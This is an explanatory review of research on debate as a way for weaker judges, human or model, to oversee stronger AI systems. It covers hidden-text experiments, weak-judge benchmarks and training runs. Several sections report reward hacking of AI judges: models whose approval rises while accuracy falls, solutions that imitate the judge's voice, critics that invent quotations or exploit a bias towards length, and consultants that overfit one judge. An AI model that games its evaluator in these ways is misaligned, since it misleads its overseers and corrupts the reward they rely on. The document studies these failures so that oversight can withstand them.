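The comparison with consultancy also has a flaw. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that Khan's AI judge was too easy to exploit. It believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so any improvement in a consultant's lies lowers the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts from the two earlier studies until it was less trusting and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better. They then trained Llama 3, a small open model with eight billion parameters, to win debates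 before this judge. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training made it more likely to write speeches like the one that eventually left the judge more confident in its side.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training, up from 31% before this training. On 433 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants the same way, the consultants also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

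Training also led debaters to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. The researchers then showed the speeches to another judge, GPT-4o. Debaters' success with the original judge correlated strongly with their success with GPT-4o (0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultants had probably learned what worked on one particular judge, which is a mild form of judge hacking.

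### What the judges were using

Debate might help by bringing out facts that one side would have left out, or by letting each side expose flaws in the other's reasoning. Irving and colleagues relied heavily on the second effect in their original argument for debate, since they assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of replies by changing what the judge saw. The judge's accuracy was 68% with one consultant, 72% when it assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the results, and 75% when it read both consultants side by side. In a real debate, where each side could reply to the other, accuracy was 77%. Most of the gain therefore came from hearing both sides, and replies added at most two points. The judge was as accurate in single-round debates, which leave no room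 for replies, as in two-round debates.

Khan and colleagues found that judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote the text and least accurate when debaters could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because the arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

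This agrees with Parrish's two studies, in which passages helped and arguments did not. The human debates are partial evidence against this. In those debates, consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet judges did worse with consultants, so the amount of quotation cannot explain the difference. Judges needed the quotations that the other side would have chosen, and perhaps also needed to know that somebody was looking for lies. Skilled people may be better at refutation than an eight-billion-parameter model, in which case the models' results understate what debate could do.

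*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (October 2025) still hides the story from the judge, on the grounds that this forces the judge to decide on the quality of the arguments alone. Khan's experiment with bare quotations makes that doubtful, because much of what the judge receives is evidence, and the judge may need very little argument to use it.

### A missing page and a missing skill

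Ruth and Omar are two imaginary judges. Ruth is judging the debate about Oda's beacon. She is as clever as the debaters and knows that people lie to their brothers. She could answer the question herself if she had read the story. Two sentences are enough for her because she can do everything else the question requires.

Omar has to decide whether a ten-page mathematical proof is correct, and he can read all of it. On page six, the proof swaps the order of two infinite sums, which is allowed under certain conditions but can otherwise change the result. One debater quotes the line and says the swap is invalid, while the other quotes it and says the swap is fine. The program verifies both quotations, but Omar could already see that the line was there.

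The honest debater can do a little better by quoting the textbook theorem that gives the conditions, but Omar may not be able to tell whether these particular sums meet them either. If the debaters can keep breaking the dispute into smaller pieces until one piece is arithmetic that Omar can check, he will reach the right answer. Irving and colleagues' original scheme works this way. If the debaters cannot break the dispute down that far, he is left with two confident experts who disagree, and he may well choose the one who writes better.

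The hidden-story experiments test a gap in information between the debaters and the judge. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment with AI judges, the debaters and the judge were the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, and differed only in access to the story. Khan and colleagues state this as a limitation and add that stronger models may in future differ from their judges in reasoning ability. Arnesen and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own setup. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), notes that hiding information does not weaken the judge's reasoning, and that when nothing was hidden, debate did not significantly beat asking the weaker judge directly.

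People who oversee a superhuman model will probably have both problems. The two overlap, since part of what Omar lacks is a theorem that somebody could show him. A debate that works for Ruth is therefore worth having, but it could still fail completely with Omar.

Some information will not fit in a quotation either. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition and practical know-how, which people build up from many examples and often cannot put into words. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is about to get worse before any single measurement shows it. Ruth could not learn that from two sentences, however well an honest debater chose them.

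### Why researchers hide a text anyway

Khan's team turned to QuALITY after other tasks had failed. They first had GPT-4 both debate and judge, with nothing hidden from the judge. Across ten question sets, including MMLU, debate did worse than the best way of asking the model directly, except on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. They then tried GPQA, thinking that harder questions might leave more room for improvement, but the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively for either answer. Finally, they had Claude 2 judge debates between stronger GPT-4 debaters. This did not help Claude 2 either, and they suspected that it was too weak to weigh the arguments.

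Debaters trained to be honest also often admitted that their assigned answer was wrong, or pointed out the mistake in their own solution. The judge of such a debate is nearly always right, but the result doesn't show whether debate can expose a determined liar. Khan and colleagues could not stop these admissions by changing the instructions. Debating about a long story made them much rarer, because a long story usually contains some lines that seem to support the wrong answer.

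They defend hiding the story on the grounds that it forces the judge to depend on the debaters. A judge who could work out the answer alone might ignore the debate, and a weak judge might misunderstand it. Hiding the story lets researchers avoid both problems by using the best model available as the judge. QuALITY also comes with careful readers' answers, so researchers can drop ambiguous questions. Michael's team adds that the setup resembles judging systems that know far more than the judge does. The story meets Irving and Askell's requirement that the text be too long to paste into the debate, and because it is fiction, general knowledge rarely helps. In 91% of the debates run by Michael's team, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%.

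Radhakrishnan was more cautious. He thought a weaker model judging a stronger one was probably closer to the situation people will eventually face, but that hiding information from the judge might produce similar dynamics and was more likely to work with 2023 models.

A reader of Khan's paper objected on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that the setup was narrow and might have quite different properties from future cases. Dan Valentine, a co-author, agreed that debate needed results in other domains. He did not think the team's failures were strong evidence against debate, since they had tried for only a few weeks and had trained no models for those tasks. He said he would think less of debate if GPT-4, judging debates between GPT-5 models with nothing hidden from it, did no better than it did alone on tasks where GPT-5 was far ahead.

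Debate's failures with weak judges, or with debaters that concede, are little evidence about how it works between capable models. But the team chose QuALITY because debate worked there, so the 88% result shows what debate can do under favourable conditions and is not an estimate of how well it will do on a new task. Later experiments have moved away from this design. Carro and colleagues used questions about real scientific developments and instead measured how much each judge knew about the topic before the debate.

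The design also works only if the judge has not read the story elsewhere. The stories are free online, and Michael and colleagues warn that a language model may have been trained on them. Khan's team tested this by giving judges only the question and answers. GPT-4 Turbo's 48% accuracy suggests that it remembered nothing useful, but researchers would have to repeat the test for each new model.

### What a checked quotation supplies

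The quotation checker gives the judge a few facts that neither debater can fake, and the judge can reason from them. The pixels in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment already worked this way, since debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not change them.

Without verified quotes from the text, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was true, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell. They also raise the possibility that a real overseer would be in this position whenever a model's knowledge comes from its training and it can cite no source.

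The story is also an unusually good authority, because Oda exists nowhere else and its text determines what happened to her. A verified quotation from a medical journal shows only that the journal printed the sentence, and another journal may have printed the opposite. An overseer would then have to judge which study was better, which takes the kind of skill that Omar lacks.

The judge also benefits from the story being short. If a sentence in it contradicts a debater's claim, the opponent can probably find it, so the opponent's silence is a reason to believe the claim. Silence is a much weaker reason when the evidence is spread over a scientific literature. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their results would carry over to questions that need that much evidence.

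Even a perfect checker can confirm only that the quoted words appear in the story. Oda's line about the batteries did appear there, but it was misleading until the other debater added the next sentence. Khan's team also found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told to ignore them.

Some real tasks offer a substitute. If one debater says that a program crashes on a certain input, the judge can have the program run on that input, and the result does not depend on which debater was more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest using simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics, and Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters on unsettled scientific questions could propose experiments for the judge to carry out. But there may be no such check on whether a ten-year research plan is wise, or whether an AI system would behave well with more power.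 Debaters on those questions could offer the judge little except arguments, and judges in Khan's experiment did worst when they had only arguments.

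## Weaker models judging stronger ones with nothing hidden

In the hidden-story experiments, the judge can't read the story. To study a judge who lacks a skill instead, like Omar with his proof, researchers show the judge everything the debaters see but choose a judge that is worse at the task. The judge is usually a weaker language model standing in for the human overseer, with a stronger model as the superhuman system.

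The weaker model stands in for a human and the stronger one for a superhuman AI, and either substitution can mislead. The stronger model may be only slightly more capable than the weaker one, and the weaker model may make different mistakes from people. Researchers accept these risks because models are cheap and can judge the same debate again under changed conditions. Elasky and colleagues estimate that each of their debates cost between a third of a cent and $1.55. Carro and colleagues, who also used human judges, recruited about 690 people and could use only 507 of the responses.

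### Where the gap comes from

The simplest way to build a gap is to pair a large or recent model with a smaller or older one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Such gaps vary widely in size. Elasky and colleagues measured theirs by having each model solve the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 12.5%. On programming problems, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B solved 68% and 59%, respectively.

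Researchers can also widen the gap by letting the debaters reason more than the judge. In the 2024 experiments, the debaters reasoned in private before each speech, while the judge answered immediately. Letting the judge reason first made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments.

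A third option is to give the debaters tools. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave some debaters, but not the judge, a calculator for school mathematics problems. The calculator probably added little, because they had asked for wrong answers based on misunderstandings rather than arithmetic slips. They suggest later versions with code execution, web search and formal verification.

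The judge and the model it judges often come from the same family, which may also affect the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest. They suspect that a model favours writing from its own family.

### Debate against the judge's own answer

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave the judge two options per question. Three datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had nothing hidden and covered exam knowledge, hard science, school mathematics, common misconceptions and formal logic. The ninth combined text with images, which the judge could also see. In the logic questions, one debater defended a correct chain of reasoning and the other defended a copy with some statements negated, such as "is" changed to "is not".

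Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine datasets. Beating the judge answering alone is a harder test. Debate usually did so when the article was hidden from the judge, but results were mixed on the five text datasets where nothing was hidden.

| Judge, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater | Debate compared with the judge alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
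| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two middle rows and conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap to study. They set Gemma aside as too weak to learn much from a debate. That explanation is plausible, but they settled on it after seeing the results.

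They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, 12 about logic and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge had failed to use the point. Experiments that hide a text from the judge cannot produce this failure, because a quotation is usually enough to settle the question.

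Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the cases where a model was assigned to defend the answer it preferred. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model's preferred answer was correct 84% of the time. With a single consultant, the judge agreed about as often when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. With an opposing debater, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. Overall accuracy with a debater was about the same as with a consultant for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones.

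Accuracy can hide an improvement in a judge. Suppose a strong model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who always agrees with it also scores 84. If an opponent helps the judge reject half of the 16 wrong answers but also persuades it to reject one in ten of the right ones, the judge still scores about 84. The judge with an opponent is probably more useful for training, though, because it rewards only half as many wrong answers.

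### Scoring the debater instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make this objection to judge accuracy in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of their mathematics problems, so a judge who believed everything it said would beat most weak judges working under a real protocol, even though that judge would provide no oversight.

They propose to measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth. The experimenters run the protocol twice, once with the AI arguing for the right answer and once with it arguing for the wrong one. They then calculate the agent score difference:

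score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and p₂ is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after hearing the AI argue for that one. They need not add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the score, ln p₁ − ln p₂, is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0, so the AI gains nothing by being honest. A negative score would mean that the AI does better by lying.

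The experiment used 100 problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as the debaters. The results use Brier scores, which cannot become infinite, instead of logarithms, so the highest possible score is 2.

| Protocol | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions one consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

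The judge's score of 1.24 when working alone corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 81% on average. The debate scores correspond to about 85%, a small gain measured on few questions with one judge. The drop with a consultant is much larger. A judge who could ask questions was easier to mislead than one who only read an argument, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation itself gave the consultant the opportunity to mislead.

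Computing the score doesn't require guessing how often a future AI would choose to lie. The score does depend on how well today's models lie when told to, as the paper acknowledges, and a model trained to be honest may lie badly. An average can also hide rare disasters, because a protocol that catches nearly every piece of dangerous code may still miss one that does serious harm. The paper therefore recommends looking at the worst scores as well.

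### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues replaced the two opposed debaters with a proposer and a critic, both played by the stronger model:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and either agrees or disagrees.
3. Both give two rounds of speeches.
4. The weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the answer must match the correct grid exactly.

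Their measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge was right when it used that label with the share of the true cases it found. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Critic's lead over judge (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
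|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +19 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +16 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +12 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −6 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1 | 67% → 53% |

The critic's lead is its macro-F1 at labelling solutions minus that of a judge who sees only the solution. The figures here are calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues publish. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input.

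In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed roughly the same. Approving a wrong solution is the worse mistake in training, because it rewards the model for faulty reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough.

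*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal of their work, describes one successful debate and one unsuccessful one. In the successful debate, a program had to build a tree, a set of points that branch out from a root, with a given number of points, n, and a given total for the sizes of all its subtrees. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, for example, the root's subtree has size 3 and each of the other two has size at least 1, so the total is at least 5.

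Without a critic, the judge tried the problem's examples and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three points with a total of 3, and saw that the program would accept an impossible request.

In the failed debate, the program was wrong only when its input was 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic pointed out this case. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

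### How far the condition reaches

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few, and they found the condition by comparing the same five pairings it explains. The critic's lead and the judge's checking were both present in all three successes and both absent in the two failures, so the experiment cannot show whether debate needs both. The evidence on checking comes from Claude Opus, which rated the judges' verdicts, and no human confirmed its ratings.

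The evidence that the critic's lead matters is better, because the researchers varied the judge directly. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, making it as strong as the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score with debate hardly changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, but its score with only a consultant rose from 69.2 to 80.5.

The results also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical and to build its own test case. A simpler prompt without these instructions helped the 35B judge when it had only a consultant, and cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate for this pairing. But the simpler prompt made gpt-oss-20B a worse judge.

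In the three successful pairings, debate brought judges to within three points of the critic's own score. A developer could have got nearly the same labels by using the critic's verdicts without a judge. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might not be trustworthy, but this critic was free to agree or disagree, and nobody had instructed or trained it to mislead. The results show that a weak judge can learn from a good critic, but the experiment didn't test whether it could resist a misleading one.

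Longer debates did not help either. A judge who saw only the critic's first contribution did as well as one who read the whole debate, and in the successful pairings the two gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A shorter process of one answer, one critique and one verdict would therefore be enough for labelling. The result also means that these debates did not use the most important step in Irving's scheme, splitting the dispute into smaller pieces.

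Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test for both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. This is practical for code, but for a research plan that nobody can grade, developers would have no labels to show that the critic is better than the judge.

Answer keys can be unreliable even for code. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, debate appeared to make the judge approve far more wrong programs than it did without one. The researchers traced this to defects in the tasks. An automated review guided by the debate transcripts flagged 646 of them for ambiguous instructions, faulty tests or similar problems. One test required a program to produce three files with the same name in one folder, which no real file system allows. In a debate, a critic can truthfully say that a good program will fail such a test, so errors in the answer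 key can do more damage to debate than to other protocols.

Math problems with a single final answer failed for a different reason. Models often reached the right number through nonsensical steps, so a critic who exposed the bad reasoning would be arguing against an answer that matched the answer key.

### The same debates before people and models

None of this shows whether a weak model behaves like a person. Carro and colleagues could compare the two because they showed both the same kind of debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

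Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not change significantly. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefits of debate may not carry over from people to weaker AI judges.

But the models had far less room to improve at the start. A judge that is right 85% of the time has few mistakes to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones, so its accuracy can fall even if debate affects it exactly as it affects people. A fairer comparison counts these two kinds of change separately. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

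| Judge | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

After debate, people abandoned a right answer about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did, and more often than the other models did. Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their minds at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have dropped to about 81%.

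These numbers are small, and the questions that a strong model gets wrong probably differ from those that puzzle people. Still, the larger models' results suggest that they had few mistakes to correct more than that they judge debates badly. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, since the share of its mistakes that it corrected was only half the share that people corrected of theirs.

The small open models, however, had plenty of room to improve, as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B started between 68% and 74%. All three lost accuracy, but only Gemma's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant.

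Much of this came from the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama was right 83.3% and 42.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had no such preference in a version of the test where the researchers gave it an opinion beforehand. Kenton and colleagues also found that model judges often favour the argument in one position, and that debate made this worse. A small model that mainly picks whichever argument it reads first is a poor substitute for a human judge, and its failure is weak evidence about debate.

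Choosing a judge for this comparison is therefore difficult, because the models that followed these debates well already knew most of the answers, and the models that knew less were easily confused by the page layout.

### Giving a model a false belief

Carro and colleagues tried to avoid this by making capable models start out wrong. They instructed each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50%, closer to people's starting accuracy.

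Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but barely changed that of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The effect varied most among judges that began with false beliefs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. People who began with a false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, although that group was too small for the change to be statistically significant on its own.

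It is unclear what the models' figures measure, because the models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave good enough reasons. Carro and colleagues admit that the two instructions may be contradictory for a model. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its mistakes after a debate. With a false assigned belief, it became more wrong, which suggests that it was following its instructions rather than weighing the arguments. A model that received a belief one paragraph earlier is also in a different position from a person who has held one for years.

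The results also depend on how researchers create the belief. Carro and colleagues report that in Rahman's study of COVID-19 and climate claims, models with assigned personas judged more accurately than people.

Human and model judges also differed in how their confidence related to accuracy. In Carro's human experiments, the answers people gave with more confidence after a debate were more often right. Among panels of models with assigned beliefs, confidence followed the belief, and judges with a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly.

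Adding more model judges did not solve this. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with an assigned belief, did not improve significantly with debate, and discussion among the copies tended to pull the minority towards the majority whether or not the majority was right. Seven judges drawn from different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different personas, so they could not tell which kind of variety had helped.

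### What kind of ignorance the judges had

Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no domain expert checked them. Some items in the answer key may therefore be wrong or ambiguous, and a judge who answered those correctly would be marked wrong. Such items are probably few, since Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the key 96% of the time after the debates, although the models may have learned from the same sources the researchers used.

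A more important limit is that some questions require knowledge rather than difficult reasoning. Anyone who knows that Concorde carried paying passengers can answer the ones about supersonic airliners. The researchers hid no document, but they told participants not to look anything up, so people depended on the debaters for facts, much as Ruth did. Carro and colleagues think this may be why people gained from debate and most models did not, because debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks.

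Elasky's judges saw the whole problem and had to work out whether a solution was right, whereas Carro's participants never had to trace a program or follow a proof. So the improvement among Carro's participants does not show that people would have checked the critic's claim about an input of 0, which gpt-oss-20B was given and got wrong.

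## Training a model against a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues had judges label finished solutions but did not train a model on the labels. RLHF and related methods use the judge's verdict as the reward. Training therefore tests whether a judge stays accurate as a model adapts to it, which a fixed set of answers cannot show.

A judge that rejects many wrong answers before training can approve most of them afterward. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models of three sizes on school arithmetic problems, using verdicts from copies of the models as the reward. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter judge approved 44% of wrong answers, compared with 65% for the 4-billion judge and 60% for the 14-billion one. After one round of training, the 8-billion judge approved 93% and the other two 89%. Picking the judge that approved the fewest wrong answers at the start would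 therefore have meant picking the one that approved the most after training. Over the whole test set, the smallest model's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the correct answers as the reward instead, the judge's approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by three points.

This can happen even when the judge is not weaker than the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on the same kind of problem, mostly against judges at least as large as they were. Average accuracy never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge, but the judge's approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, a judge three times the model's size ended up approving every answer while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The fooled judges mostly approved ordinary mistakes.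 For example, one problem asked how many pictures three children drew. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge with more than four times as many parameters accepted the answer.

Wang found that judges initially better at telling right from wrong were fooled less deeply, and that the size of the gap between judge and model did not explain how soon the hacking began. But the models were tiny by current standards, the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged.

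A judge's weakness also does no harm until the model finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a check in which a model produced answers of the exploitable kind only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. An experiment with a model that explores little can therefore make a judge look robust.

### A stronger model and a frozen judge

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues uses far more capable models. The one in training is of the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen throughout. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The training runs like this:

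1. The model reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. In the debate version, the same model, now acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. Six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

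The baseline leaves out the critic and is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. Another run serves as the ceiling and is the only one that rewards the model for matching the answer key.

The judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The stronger model starts slightly below that but soon overtakes the judge, so the gap opens during training. The gap is narrow, since even the model trained on the answer key peaks only about 11 points above the judge.

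To see whether the judge stays accurate, Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. Perfect judging gives an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. In an invented example, a model gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge approves 60 of the right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.64. Later in training, the model still gets 70 right, but the judge now approves 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The model's reward rises from 66 approvals to 92, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

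The baseline followed much the same pattern. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions included remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic added, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level.

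Debate's PGR of 0.45 comes from the peak accuracies of debate, the baseline and the run on the answer key:

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The ceiling in this calculation comes from a single training run. If it were 75.85%, the bottom of Kenton and colleagues' range, the same two points would give a PGR of 0.66. They also concede that their statistics overstate how certain debate's lead is, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

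The calculation also favors the baseline because it compares each run at its best point, which a developer could not find without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's steadiness more useful in practice than its slightly higher peak, which seems right.

They also trained on only a fifth of the problems. The gain in the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than the gain in mathematical skill did. They attribute this to a judge making much the same errors on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, persuasion is easier to learn than mathematics, and a small number of hackable questions could affect a model's behaviour on all the others.

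### Critics that win too easily

For these runs, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and took reward away from critics that went over. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques. Because the judge was biased towards length, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed.

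The limit stopped the collapse, but the critic still developed bad habits. Its default instructions were to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Critics instructed to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way, since they had the same reward. In their summary, Kenton and colleagues consider this partly acceptable. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, and they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They worry that a critic restricted to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle flaw.

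The experimenters also knew they needed a limit because they could see accuracy collapse. Without an answer key, they would still easily notice a problem if a critic won nearly every debate, but not if it won only slightly too often.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The baseline model hacked this judge very quickly. One critique helped, and adding a reply from the solver, which had made no difference with the normal judge, helped further. With both, accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues think this suggests that how fast a judge's MCC declines may matter more than where it starts.

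The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. In the setup with one critique and the weak judge, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it answered in capital letters and accused the critic in turn, although the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

In one smaller experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for labelling solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, so being able to recognise a mistake was not enough to bring the judge to the right verdict. In a second experiment, they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, perhaps because solving the problem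 was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is much weaker than a habit acquired in training.

### Whether the critic has to adapt

Preliminary runs with a critic that was not being trained did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. A cheaper 2026 experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment suggests otherwise. The group used selection to imitate training. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge scored the results. The group then calculated how often the solver would be correct if it could pick the highest-scoring of several solutions.

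With no critic, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs, even as the judge's ratings rose. On the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic undid the losses on programming and proofs. Letting the critic pick its most effective critiques made no detectable difference. Letting the solver reply helped on the programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

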